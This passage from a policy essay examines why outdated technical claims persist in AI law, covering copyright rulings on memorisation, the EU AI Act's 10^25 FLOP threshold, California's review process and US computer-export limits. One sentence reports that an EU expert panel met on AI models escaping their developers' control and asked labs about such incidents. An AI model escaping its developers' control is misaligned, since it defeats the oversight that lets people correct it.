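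A week earlier, the High Court in London had rejected Getty Images' main remaining copyright claim against Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The judge held that a model that does not store or reproduce copyright works is not an "infringing copy". The two courts had different evidence and questions before them, although The Decoder describes their rulings as directly contradictory. Getty had dropped its claims about training and outputs, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. Getty argued instead that making the weights would have infringed copyright if Stability AI had done it in Britain, according to Adde's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2026). That argument did not require Getty to show that anyone could recover a particular photograph.

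Stable Diffusion can reproduce some of its training images. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues took 350,000 of the most duplicated images in its training data, generated 500 pictures from each image's caption, and found about 100 near-copies. The London ruling is therefore weak support for the general claim that image models contain no copies, though it may well be right about the photographs in the case.

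Part of the remaining disagreement is purely legal. Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the Munich court stretched the meaning of "reproduction" by applying it to a side effect of training. Someone who accepts that the lyrics are recoverable could still agree with him.

Neither ruling is final. Getty received permission in December 2025 to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" (Tobitt, 2025) and took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). OpenAI's appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, when the Munich court also ruled largely for GEMA against the music generator Suno, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026). That ruling can also be appealed.

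### How quickly each kind of text moved

| Source | Date | Does the model contain training data? | Later status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg authority | July 2024 | No personal data | Replaced by the EDPB opinion |
| EDPB | December 2024 | Sometimes; decide case by case | The authority in Hamburg now applies it |
| US Copyright Office | May 2025 | Sometimes; depends on what the model retained | Issued as a pre-publication version |
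| High Court, London | 4 November 2025 | No copies in Stable Diffusion | Appealed |
| Regional Court, Munich | 11 November 2025 | Yes, the lyrics in the case | Appealed |

Regulators issuing guidance were the quickest both to adopt the error and to correct it. The EDPB contradicted the Hamburg paper after five months, helped by a legal deadline of eight weeks for such opinions, which its chair could extend by six more. Courts took longer, with GEMA waiting a year for a first judgment and Getty almost three, not counting appeals. But the Munich court could examine output from a named model, which the Hamburg authority had not done.

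Neither the GDPR (2016) nor the EU directive behind the copyright exception that OpenAI invoked (2019) mentions language models. Their broad terms, "personal data" and "reproduction", let regulators and judges change their answer as the evidence changed, without new legislation. The same breadth let the Hamburg authority publish a technical claim that no legislature had examined. By July 2024, the extraction studies had already refuted the claim that models never contain training data. The narrower claim that extraction takes disproportionate effort was defensible then but is now outdated, at least for famous books.

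## Why outdated claims stay in legal texts

Hamburg's data protection authority gave up its claim about language models within a year of publishing it. The EU's compute threshold has stood at 10^25 since 2023, although critics on several sides want a different figure. People offer seven main explanations for why claims stay in legal texts after the evidence stops supporting them: laws are hard to amend, drafters copy existing text, qualifiers in the research paper are missing from the statute, nobody is responsible for checking, firms and officials have adapted to the old figure, somebody benefits from it, or nobody agrees on a replacement. Almost any old rule fits several of these explanations, so a useful way to test one is to check something that it alone predicts.

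### The cost of changing a rule

Officials may leave a wrong figure in place if correcting it would take years. American administrative lawyers call this slowing of rulemaking ossification. Thomas McGarity argued in a 1992 article that since the mid-1970s courts, Congress and the White House had attached so many requirements to federal rulemaking that it had become slow and rigid. If he was right, agencies after the mid-1970s should have issued fewer rules, taken longer over them, abandoned more of them and switched to informal guidance.

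Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked these predictions against 2,718 final rules that the US Interior Department issued after public comment between 1950 and 1990, on subjects from endangered species to mining. They compared proposals from before 1976 with later ones:

| Measure | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
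| Final rules finished within 200 days of the proposal | About 80% | About 40% |
| Final rules finished within a year | About 90% | About 65% |

The number of rules per year rose by more than half, and the department did not shift towards rules issued without public comment. Rulemaking slowed, but only 17 rules took five years or more. Some of the extra time went into explanation, as the average National Park Service proposal grew from 1,161 words to 3,206.

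Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the thesis concerns only controversial, high-stakes rules, of which agencies issue about a hundred a year. He also objected that the study counts time only from the published proposal, although agencies do much of their work before then. A study of 90 rulemakings at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had found an average of four years before the proposal and a year and a half after it. Pierce applied that ratio to the Interior Department and suggested that most of its rules really took six to eight years. That extrapolation goes too far, since the EPA rules set limits on toxic air pollution and Pierce himself says that most rulemaking is uncontroversial and quick. But the Interior data cannot show how long a major rule takes from start to finish.

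Other studies mostly support the sceptics' view. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, a 2010 paper by the same two researchers, covered all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural requirements might even speed rules up at first. For *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, Yackee and Yackee (2025) surveyed 1,460 state agency leaders, whose answers suggest that their agencies issue many rules and issue them quickly. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes an earlier study of 150 EPA rules, which found barely any link between White House review and how long a rule took.

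The main weakness of this research for studying outdated claims is that it counts only proposed rules. If officials never propose an update because they expect a fight, it doesn't appear in the data. Yackee and Yackee say they could not test for this.

Lawmakers have already reopened several AI laws, which allows a more direct test of whether outdated claims survive because laws are difficult to amend. The EU's 2026 amendment left the 10^25 threshold and the open-source exemption for models unchanged, New York's rewrite of the RAISE Act kept its 10^26 threshold, and California's 2025 amendment kept the old wording on watermark removal. These provisions stayed even though the laws were already being amended, so procedure was not the main obstacle. The main obstacle may have been reaching agreement, since negotiators who want a quick amendment have good reason to leave out anything contentious.

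### Rereading a statute after Loper Bright

An agency can sometimes update a law without amending it by reading the same words differently. American courts made this fairly easy for forty years. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently, and the agency could later change its reading.

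The US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* on 28 June 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now find the best reading of a statute themselves, and they treat its meaning as fixed at enactment. They may still give weight to the agency's view, but it is more persuasive if the agency adopted it early and has kept to it. An agency that changes its reading because the technology has changed is therefore at a disadvantage. At oral argument, Justice Elena Kagan, who later dissented, gave AI as an example of a subject on which Congress cannot foresee the questions its laws will raise.

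The ruling left agencies more room where Congress expressly lets them make a decision. Suppose a federal law regulates "frontier models" without defining them. An agency that reads the term as 10^26 operations in 2027 and 10^27 in 2029 would have to convince a judge that the second reading is the best one. If the law instead regulates "frontier models, as defined by the Secretary of Commerce", the agency mainly has to stay within the limits Congress set and give good reasons. Courts still defer to agencies on questions of fact, such as what a model of a given size can do.

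*Loper Bright* does not explain why any of the four claims has lasted. The American compute thresholds now in force are in state laws, and each state decides how far its courts defer to its own agencies. Idaho, Indiana and Nebraska passed bills against such deference in 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Administrative State 2024 Legislation Report*. The ruling matters more for a future federal law, whose drafters can no longer rely on an agency to update a vague term.

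### Copied text and lost qualifiers

Legislators often copy text from interest groups and other states. In 2019 USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity used software to compare nearly a million bills with model legislation written by interest groups. They found at least 10,000 bills from the previous eight years that were copied almost entirely from model legislation, and more than 2,100 of them had become law. *Copy and Paste Lawmaking* (Jansa, Hansen and Gray, 2019) found that state legislatures with less staff and time copied more from states that had acted earlier. Neither study checked whether the copied text was out of date, so neither shows that copying preserves mistakes.

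Copying may keep outdated claims in law after their source has changed. The 10^26 threshold spread through state laws after President Trump had revoked the order it came from, and the phrase "human-defined objectives" remains in an American statute three years after the OECD dropped it. Once several laws share a figure, each legislature also has a reason to wait for the others to change it, because a state that changes it alone makes developers follow two rules. But copying can spread corrections too, as when Colorado adopted the OECD's new definition. Copying does little to explain the watermark provisions, because the EU and California worded theirs differently.

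Lost qualifiers mainly explain how a claim became too strong. They help explain its survival only if they would have told later readers when to review the claim. For example, Anderljung and colleagues suggested that the 10^26 threshold should fall as models improve. A legislature that copied that suggestion along with the number would have had a built-in reason to revisit the threshold.

The opposite happened with watermarks, where the EU and California added a feasibility qualifier that the White House commitments lacked. The qualifier may be helping the claim survive, because a provider whose watermark fails can say that nothing better was feasible, and nobody has to admit that the law requires something unattainable.

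### Claims that nobody has the job of checking

Retracted research shows how outdated claims persist when responsibility for correcting them exists only in theory. A retraction is a dated and unusually clear notice that a finding no longer stands. For *The spread of retracted research into policy literature*, Malkov, Yaqub and Siepel (2023) searched three databases and found that policy documents had cited 2.3% of retracted papers, often after the retraction.

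Besançon, Cabanac and Weber-Boer, in *Retracted Publications Referenced in Clinical Guidelines*, matched 20,553 medical guidelines against 63,047 retractions and found 398 pairs in which a guideline cited a paper after its retraction. They read a random sample of 42 pairs, in which no guideline mentioned the retraction and only two expressed any doubt about the paper. They could not find a retraction notice for four of the 42, so up to a tenth of the pairs may be errors in the data.

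Wikipedia helps to separate this explanation from the difficulty of amendment, because almost anyone can correct an article in minutes without permission. But correcting a citation to a retracted paper took a median of 3.68 years, according to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*, which reports on *When Collaborative Maintenance Falls Short* (2025). Claims can evidently last for years even when they are easy to change.

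Retractions seem to work better when they get attention. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (2025) compared retracted papers with similar unretracted ones and found that the most cited retracted papers generally lost the largest share of their later citations. The best-known case is Andrew Wakefield's fraudulent 1998 paper linking a vaccine to autism. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* found that 38.2% of the works citing it between 2005 and 2010 noted its partial retraction. From 2011 to 2018, after the journal had fully retracted it, 71.7% noted a retraction. The full retraction and the publicity came together, so we can't tell from these figures which mattered more. Most retractions get no such publicity. In biomedical articles generally, only 5.4% of passages citing a retracted paper mention the retraction, according to a 2021 study cited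 in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026).

Outdated technical claims in law are probably harder to catch than retracted papers, because no journal issues a notice when a claim such as "open models are a year behind" stops being true. The Hamburg claim fits this explanation well, since nobody had to answer it until the Irish authority put a formal question to the European Data Protection Board. The compute thresholds fit it poorly, because they are well known and several laws already direct officials to review them.

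### People who have adapted to the old claim

Dickinson and Frazier (2025) write in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that a new statute "spawns compliance regimes that develop their own constituencies". Companies hire staff, write procedures and sign contracts around a figure in the statute, and officials organise their work around it. Khutsishvili (2025) writes in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* that bureaucracies need fixed categories to function, and therefore expects the Act's categories to be hard to revise.

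If this is right, resistance to change will grow as a rule ages, and some firms will oppose even changes that would reduce their duties, because they have already paid to comply. Enforcement of most AI law has barely begun, so it is too early to look for either effect there.

Finding someone who gains from an old claim proves little about why it survives, because every rule benefits somebody. Developers of open models gain from the open-source exemption. OpenAI gains from a 10^26 threshold if, as Epoch AI estimates, GPT-5 does not reach it. To blame such a group for a claim's survival, a checker needs evidence that the group worked to keep the claim and that the rule would otherwise have changed.

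California's old flammability standard for furniture tested whether foam could resist a small open flame. Dickinson and Frazier cite it as an example of how one state's rule can become a national standard, because it spread potentially toxic flame retardants across the country. The Chicago Tribune reported in 2012 that the largest makers of those chemicals had funded a group that campaigned against changing the standard. California replaced the open-flame test in 2013.

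In the dispute over training data, trade associations such as Bitkom and BVDW also defended the old claim, which would have benefited their members, but European regulators still changed their position.

### No agreed replacement

An outdated figure may stay in a legal text because people agree that it is wrong but not on what should replace it. If so, the text would change soon after a workable substitute appeared, even if opposition continued. The American limits on supercomputer exports fit this pattern. Officials raised the limit repeatedly, so amending it was not difficult, but they kept the same measure of computing speed for years after it had stopped working. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* notes that a new measure, weighted teraflops, replaced it in 2006.

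AI compute thresholds are in a similar position, because critics who agree that a figure is outdated still disagree about whether to raise or lower it. The data protection board, by contrast, could replace "models contain no personal data" with a test that authorities already knew how to apply.

Legislators can also use disagreement as an excuse to leave an outdated claim in place. Even if they cannot agree on a number, they can state its purpose, which would narrow the dispute.

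The seven explanations fare very differently across the four cases. The ratings below are judgements, and "too early" means that the rules are too new to tell:

| Explanation | Compute thresholds | Watermark wording | Open-weight exemptions | Training data in models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment is costly | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Drafters copy text | Strong in the US | Weak | Weak | Weak |
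| Qualifiers get lost | Partial | Contradicted | Weak | Partial |
| Nobody checks | Weak | Plausible | Plausible | Strong |
| Compliance has grown around it | Too early | Too early | Too early | Weak |
| Somebody gains | Unproven | Unproven | Plausible | Weak |
| No agreed replacement | Strong | Weak | Partial | Weak |

### When leaving a claim alone is right

Some old figures should stay. The argument for this has four premises, and they do not all support the same conclusion.

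Predictable thresholds are useful to developers, who plan training runs many months ahead. A threshold that changes without warning could put a half-finished model under duties that nobody planned for. That is a good reason to announce changes early and exempt runs already under way, but not to keep the old figure indefinitely, because a published timetable is also predictable. An outdated threshold can even make the law less predictable if the regulator compensates by designating models one at a time.

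A rough numerical threshold is also easy to apply. Montana had no numerical daytime speed limit from 1995 to 1998, only a duty to drive reasonably. The state's highest court found that standard too vague, and legislators restored a numerical limit. This supports having a number, but an updated number is no harder to apply than an outdated one. The ease of applying a threshold also has to outweigh the harm from misclassifying models, which grows as more of them end up on the wrong side.

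Frequent change invites lobbying, which is a serious objection to open-ended revision. New York's RAISE Act, for example, lost its coverage of distilled models when legislators reopened it. But lobbyists can also defend an old text, which is easier because they only have to prevent a vote. A review limited to one figure, with published evidence, gives them less to bargain over than a general amendment.

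Finally, a consensus may return to an earlier view. For example, the measured gap between open and closed models has narrowed since 2024, but one analysis finds it widening again. A legislature that rewrote its rules after each change would have done more harm than good. Waiting therefore makes sense for trends and rankings, but not for universal claims that a counterexample has already refuted. No later result can make it true, for instance, that trained models never contain training text.

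These premises can justify keeping a boundary that its drafters knew was rough, but not leaving a false statement of fact in guidance, where people rely on it as a description of the technology.

### Whether to write such claims into law at all

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) proposes avoiding the problem by passing far fewer laws about particular technologies. It argues that legislators cannot know how a technology will develop, and that the companies they want to regulate are the best organised to influence them. Detailed rules are therefore likely to be wrong, to favour large firms and to outlast their usefulness. The general law of fraud, negligence, contract and defective products does not depend on forecasts, because it relies on standards such as reasonable care, which a judge applies after a dispute has arisen and the facts are known.

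The training-data cases partly support this argument, because regulators and courts could change their answers without new legislation. But the Hamburg authority still made a technical mistake despite the general wording.

Two of Dickinson's own examples show that broad wording can age badly. The Copyright Act of 1976 was deliberately neutral about technology, yet home video recorders and streaming produced disputes that Congress had not foreseen. A US computer crime law from the 1980s punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access", and federal courts disagreed for years about what that meant. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the phrase does not cover someone who misuses information they were entitled to see. Dickinson also relies on the ossification thesis and calls the resulting delays "catastrophic" for fields like AI, a stronger claim than the studies of rulemaking support.

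The approach works least well for harm that a court cannot undo, because lawsuits mostly compensate people afterwards and no developer could pay for the damage from a pandemic. Dickinson and Frazier accept that new systemic risks may call for narrow, temporary statutes. Such a statute still has to specify which developers it covers, which requires a compute threshold or some other technical claim.

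### Finding the cause

The remedy depends on why the claim has survived, and a checker can often tell from the public record:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Officials drafted an update, but it stalled in procedure | Amendment is costly | Move the detail into a text that officials can change faster |
| A US court rejected an agency's updated reading of a term | The statute did not give the agency power to define it | Ask the legislature to grant that power expressly |
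| Several laws share an unusual phrase or figure whose source has changed | Copying | Amend the laws together, or have them refer to one maintained definition |
| The original paper contains a condition that the law lacks | A lost qualifier | Restore the condition, or narrow the claim to what the paper supports |
| Nobody defends the claim, and no official can say when anyone last checked it | Nobody has the job | Name a responsible office and a date for a published answer |
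| Firms oppose even a change that would lighten their duties | Compliance has grown around the figure | Announce the change early and let the old and new rules overlap |
| Most of the evidence for the claim comes from a group that it benefits | Somebody gains | Commission independent evidence and publish who lobbied |
| Critics agree that the figure is wrong but want to move it in opposite directions | No agreed replacement | Settle the purpose of the rule first, then the figure |
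| The drafters called the line approximate, and it makes no more mistakes than they expected | The claim is not outdated | Leave it in place and record the date of the check |

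## Ways to build updating into a rule, and how they have worked

A legislature that expects a technical claim to go out of date can decide in advance who will change the rule and when. There are eight common methods. Some require a decision by an official or a legislature, some change the rule automatically, and others leave the text unchanged but allow case-by-case decisions about how it applies.

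### Methods that need someone to decide

A legislature can give the executive power to amend a particular figure in a law. In the EU, the Commission does this through a delegated act. It normally publishes a draft for four weeks of comment and then adopts it. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, or six if they extend the period. A new figure can therefore take effect about four months after officials finish a draft. Companies get some warning, and the figure in force is always clear. When this method fails, it is usually because officials never start work on an amendment.

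A similar American attempt also failed. President Biden's 2023 order on AI required the Commerce Department to define which models developers had to report. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that kept the order's threshold of 10^26 operations, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order four months later.

Legal deadlines help somewhat, but regulators can still miss them. An EU law on biocides required the European Commission to adopt criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting chemicals by 13 December 2013. The Commission missed the date, Sweden sued, and in December 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. Sweden's case would have been much harder to prove without a date in the law. The Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017, almost four years late.

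In a periodic review, an agency reports at set intervals and the legislature decides whether to amend the law. Companies lose almost no certainty, because the law stays the same until legislators vote, but legislators can also ignore the report. The EU AI Act requires a yearly review of its lists of banned practices and high-risk uses, though not of its compute threshold. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the first review, in May 2026, found no immediate need to change the high-risk list but identified a possible gap for systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The amendment that closed the gap appeared in the EU's Official Journal two months later, which is about as fast as a review can work. But Parliament and Council had reached political agreement on the amendment in the same month as the review, so the review may have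 endorsed a change that was already coming.

A sunset clause makes a provision expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Legislators must vote to keep the provision, but they can do so without looking at the evidence again. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act to expire at the end of 2005, extended them briefly, and made 14 of them permanent in March 2006. A rule can also remain in effect after the statute behind it expires. The Export Administration Act, under which the United States restricted computer exports, lapsed in 1994 and again in 2001. Both times the president declared a national emergency and used emergency powers to keep the controls in force.

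### Methods that change the rule automatically

A legislature can tie a figure to a formula. American law requires companies to notify the government of large mergers before completing them. Congress set the basic threshold at $50 million in 2000 and indexed it to the size of the national economy, so the Federal Trade Commission calculates a new figure each year. The threshold was $126.4 million by 2025. Companies can easily predict the next figure, and officials don't have to negotiate it.

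This works because statisticians measure the economy regularly and it seldom grows by more than a few percent a year. Estimates of AI progress are far less reliable, and an error in a formula's annual rate compounds. Suppose a formula cuts a compute threshold to a third every year, but the compute needed for a given capability only halves. After four years, the threshold is (2/3)^4, or about a fifth, of what it should be.

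*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests adjusting the threshold when a new result arrives instead of forecasting a rate. It proposes an international system for halting dangerous training runs, in which an expert panel would regularly revise the compute limit. The panel could adjust the limit when a model reached a given level on a broad set of capability tests with less compute than the previous best. For example, if the limit was 10^25 FLOP and a new model reached that capability level with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the panel might lower the limit to that amount.

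This approach tracks measured progress, but a single unusual model could change the rule for everyone, and outsiders often cannot estimate a model's training compute to within a factor of two. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not specify which tests to use, and they recommend a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

A definition can also refer to the most advanced models instead of a number. Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Nobody has to amend this definition when better models appear. But a developer cannot tell from its own records whether its model meets the definition, because the answer depends on what competitors have released. And because the definition is based on rank, a model slightly behind the leaders can fall outside it and still be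 dangerous.

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, write and regularly update a definition based on the capabilities that create the risks. This would avoid the problem with ranking models. It would also return the decision to officials, so it would need a deadline.

A law can also refer to an outside technical standard. It can cite whatever edition is current, which gives the standards body some power over the law, or one particular edition, which then goes out of date. American federal agencies generally have to cite a particular edition, and later editions have no legal force until the agency amends its rule.

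In the AI Act, EU lawmakers relied on standards that did not exist yet. In Recital 2 of the 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council cite the delay in those standards as one reason complying with the Act had become more burdensome than expected. Partly because of the late standards, they postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and education by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2028.

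### Methods that decide case by case

A rebuttable presumption is a legal conclusion that holds unless the affected party proves otherwise. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP. With the notification, the developer can argue that the model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risk. This lets the Commission correct individual mistakes without changing the threshold for everyone.

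A developer has good reason to rebut such a presumption if the threshold wrongly covers its model, but no reason to volunteer for the duties if the threshold wrongly misses it. The Commission has to find the missed models itself. Rebuttals also become a greater burden as the threshold ages, because the Act makes rebuttal an exception, and an old threshold gives more developers a reasonable case for one.

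A legislature can write a technology-neutral duty, such as reasonable care, and leave regulators and courts to apply it to new systems. The text seldom needs amending, but companies may not learn what it requires until somebody complains or sues, and courts may interpret it differently.

| Method | Who acts | Trigger | Time | Cost in certainty | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | Executive | Its own decision, or a deadline | About four months from a finished draft in the EU | Low | Officials never start |
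| Review that recommends | An agency, then the legislature | Calendar | Often a year per report, plus the time to amend | Very low | Legislators ignore the report |
| Sunset clause | Legislature | Expiry date | Usually several years | High as the date approaches | Renewal without a fresh look at the evidence |
| Formula | An agency does the arithmetic | Calendar or new data | Almost immediate | Low if the index is stable | Errors compound |
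| Definition relative to the best models | Developers and regulators compare models | A major release | Immediate | High | Rank replaces danger |
| Outside standard | Standards body | A new edition | Often years | Moderate | Standards arrive late or the law fixes an old edition |
| Rebuttable presumption | Developer | A model crosses the line | Weeks or months per model | Moderate | Misses models below the line |
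| Technology-neutral duty | Regulators and courts | A complaint or lawsuit | Months for guidance, a year or more in court | High | Conflicting answers, often after harm |

### The EU's power to change the compute threshold

The AI Act combines several of these methods. Article 3(64) sets the target relative to the best models, Article 51(2) presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP meets it, and Article 51(3) gives the Commission power to change that figure. According to the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts "when necessary" for the thresholds "to reflect the state of the art". This duty has no deadline, and the Commission itself decides when a change is necessary.

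The European Commission has said that it could use this power to adjust the figure, introduce additional thresholds, or both. It says the aim is to keep singling out the most advanced models, which suggests that any new figure would be higher. Article 51(3) also lets the Commission add to the benchmarks and indicators that identify such models.

In a paper dated 20 January 2025, France urged the Commission to revise the threshold and the related criteria by 2 August, when the rules on general-purpose models would take effect, as Bertuzzi and Comte reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (2025). The same paper called for a pause in new legislation. A delegated act suited both requests because it would change the threshold without reopening the Act.

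The August date passed without a change. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that the Commission preferred to keep the threshold out of its broader simplification of digital rules because it could change the figure on its own.

The broader reform, Regulation 2026/1744, went from proposal to law in about eight months without changing Article 51. The supposedly quicker method, in which the Commission updates the threshold alone, had produced nothing almost two years after France's request. The Commission's power to act alone may even have contributed to the delay by giving negotiators a reason to leave the threshold out of the bill. This is an inference from the sequence of events, but it fits the Commission's stated preference.

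An internal Commission document from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis. But it also "de-prioritised" the criteria for designating a model as having systemic risk, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*. Those criteria guide the Commission when it designates a model below the threshold, so they could make up for an outdated figure. It was unclear whether the Commission would do any work on them in 2026. Bertuzzi reported that by April the Commission had still not committed to changing the figure.

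In June 2026 the European Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whose tasks include advising on how to classify general-purpose models. The Commission lists measuring compute among their areas of expertise. The members include Markus Anderljung, lead author on the 2023 paper that offered 10^26 as an example, and Yoshua Bengio, who has supported revising the European threshold. The panel is therefore well qualified to recommend a new threshold.

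So far the panel's published work has been on other subjects. In October it held a special meeting on AI models escaping their developers' control, and it later contributed questions for the AI Office to put to OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents. At its meeting on 23 November, it planned initial work on model evaluations, loss of control, manipulation, and cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The threshold is not on that list, although members could propose further topics. Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also does not mention the threshold in its summary of the national governments' AI Board meeting five days earlier. Officials may still have discussed it, since neither summary is a full record.

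In early December 2026 the figure therefore remains 10^25, with no announced date for changing it. If the Commission adopted a delegated act this month, the act would normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest, or in June if Parliament or the Council extended the objection period.

The presumption no longer matches its target well. Article 3(64) refers to the most advanced models, which now far surpass GPT-4, yet a new model trained with as much compute as GPT-4 would still initially have the extra duties. Its developer could use the comparison in Article 3(64) to argue that it should be released from them. The AI Office would then have to spend staff time assessing the argument, which is one drawback of leaving the figure unchanged.

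A new figure would not change the fact that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. Three civil society groups raise this problem in an open letter that Uuk describes. They want the EU to build its own capacity to check those declarations, including how much compute companies have used.

### California's yearly review

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend to the legislature, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether and how to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department cannot change the definitions itself. The first deadline is four weeks away, so the process has no track record yet.

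The law gives the department more direction than Article 51(3) gives the Commission. It calls for a definition of "frontier model" that covers models at the frontier of AI development, whereas many compute laws leave open whether they target the leading models. The department should also consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complicated that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute does well on all three criteria, so the department may well keep it as the measure and change only the threshold.

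The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in federal law, as far as the state law's purposes allow, which could slow updates. The federal discussion draft released in June 2026 took its 10^26 figure from the states. If Congress enacted the draft, California would have to consider matching a federal definition copied from its own, and each government could cite the other as a reason not to change.

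Even if the department recommended a change on 1 January 2027, the change would probably not apply until January 2028, because California's legislature usually finishes its year in September and most bills take effect the following January. If the compute used for leading models kept growing fivefold a year, it would be five times as large by then. Legislators could allow for this by choosing a figure for the year when it will apply, but they would have to rely on a forecast.

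### Limits on computer exports, 1991 to 2006

No AI rule has been in force long enough to show how updating works over many years. American controls on exports of fast computers have. From 1991 officials rated computers in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second, which they calculated from a machine's design. (Unlike training compute, this is a speed.)

In October 1995 President Clinton sorted countries into four tiers. The third tier had about 50 countries, including China, India and Russia, and sellers needed a licence to export a computer there if it exceeded these limits:

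| Announced | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) | Months since the last change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 | |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 | 45 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 | 7 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | 7 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | 4 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | 12 |

(*The Governance Misspecification Problem* dates the 85,000 limit to 2000, but Clinton announced it on 10 January 2001.)

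Over the whole period, the civilian limit doubled about every 16 months, close to the pace of improvement in computer chips. But it did not change for the first 45 months. No law required officials to review it by a particular date.

In the meantime Congress had made changes harder. In 1996 the American company Silicon Graphics sold computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory without a licence, and many members of Congress concluded that the controls had become too loose. The defence authorisation act for 1998 required companies to notify the Commerce Department ten days before selling a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS to any buyer in a third-tier country. The president could raise the notice level, but only 180 days after sending Congress a report justifying the change.

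Ordinary products reached the notice level before the government could raise it. In July 1999, Clinton announced that the level would rise from 2,000 to 6,500 MTOPS. In August, Apple launched the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer whose faster versions exceeded the old level. The new level did not apply until January 2000, so for several months export law treated some home computers like supercomputers, a fact Apple used in its advertising.

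In 1999 Clinton also promised to review the limits every six months. Reviews now had a schedule, but each new notice level took effect only after a waiting period of about six months, when it was nearly obsolete. The 6,500 level took effect in January 2000, and Clinton announced its replacement on 1 February. That replacement took effect in mid-August, about two weeks before he announced another increase. Congress cut the waiting period to 60 days in October 2000.

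The waiting period might have been justified if it had produced better decisions. The law required the president's report to say whether other countries already sold such computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. The General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found the reports inadequate. In 2002, for example, it concluded that the report behind the 190,000 limit had not fully dealt with any of the three subjects. It also said the change would let countries of concern buy machines they had found difficult to build themselves.

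In 1998, the GAO had made a similar criticism of the 1995 limits. Officials had relied heavily on a study by Stanford researchers, which concluded that governments could no longer control the spread of computers rated at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. The GAO said the study lacked evidence for this conclusion and did not examine what other countries might do with the machines. The conclusion may still have been right, since buyers soon had many ways to get such computing power.

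In December 2000 the GAO went further and called the whole system ineffective, because buyers could get around the limits by building clusters and MTOPS was no longer a valid measure of what a computer could do. It recommended that experts look for other ways to protect national security. Officials raised the MTOPS limit twice more in the next 13 months.

They replaced the measure only in April 2006, more than five years after that report. The United States coordinated its controls with about 40 other countries, and those countries agreed on the new measure in December 2005. It is called adjusted peak performance, and its unit is the weighted teraflop. One teraflop is a trillion floating-point operations per second. To rate a computer, officials multiply each processor's speed by a weight, 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and 0.3 for others,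 and then add up the results:

adjusted peak performance = Σ (weight × speed in teraflops)

The first limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops. Speed was multiplied by 0.3 for ordinary processors and 0.9 for vector processors, so computers using them reached the limit at 2.5 and about 0.83 teraflops respectively. Vector processors had the higher weight because machines using them did better on many scientific problems than their raw speed suggested. People could still link smaller computers together, so the new measure corrected only one of the two faults the auditors had found.

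The updates came late because there was at first no schedule for review, and later the waiting period was as long as the interval between reviews. Adopting a new measure also required agreement among dozens of governments, while the president could raise the old limit much more easily, so officials kept changing the number after the measure itself had stopped working. The same could happen with the EU AI Act's compute threshold, since Article 51(3) makes it easier to raise the 10^25 FLOP figure than to stop using training compute as the proxy.

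### Password guidance that changed

In 2003 Bill Burr, a manager at the US standards agency NIST, drafted guidance on passwords that organisations around the world later turned into strict rules. These rules required people to use capital letters, digits and symbols and to choose a new password every few months. They rest on the technical claim that such requirements make passwords much harder to guess.

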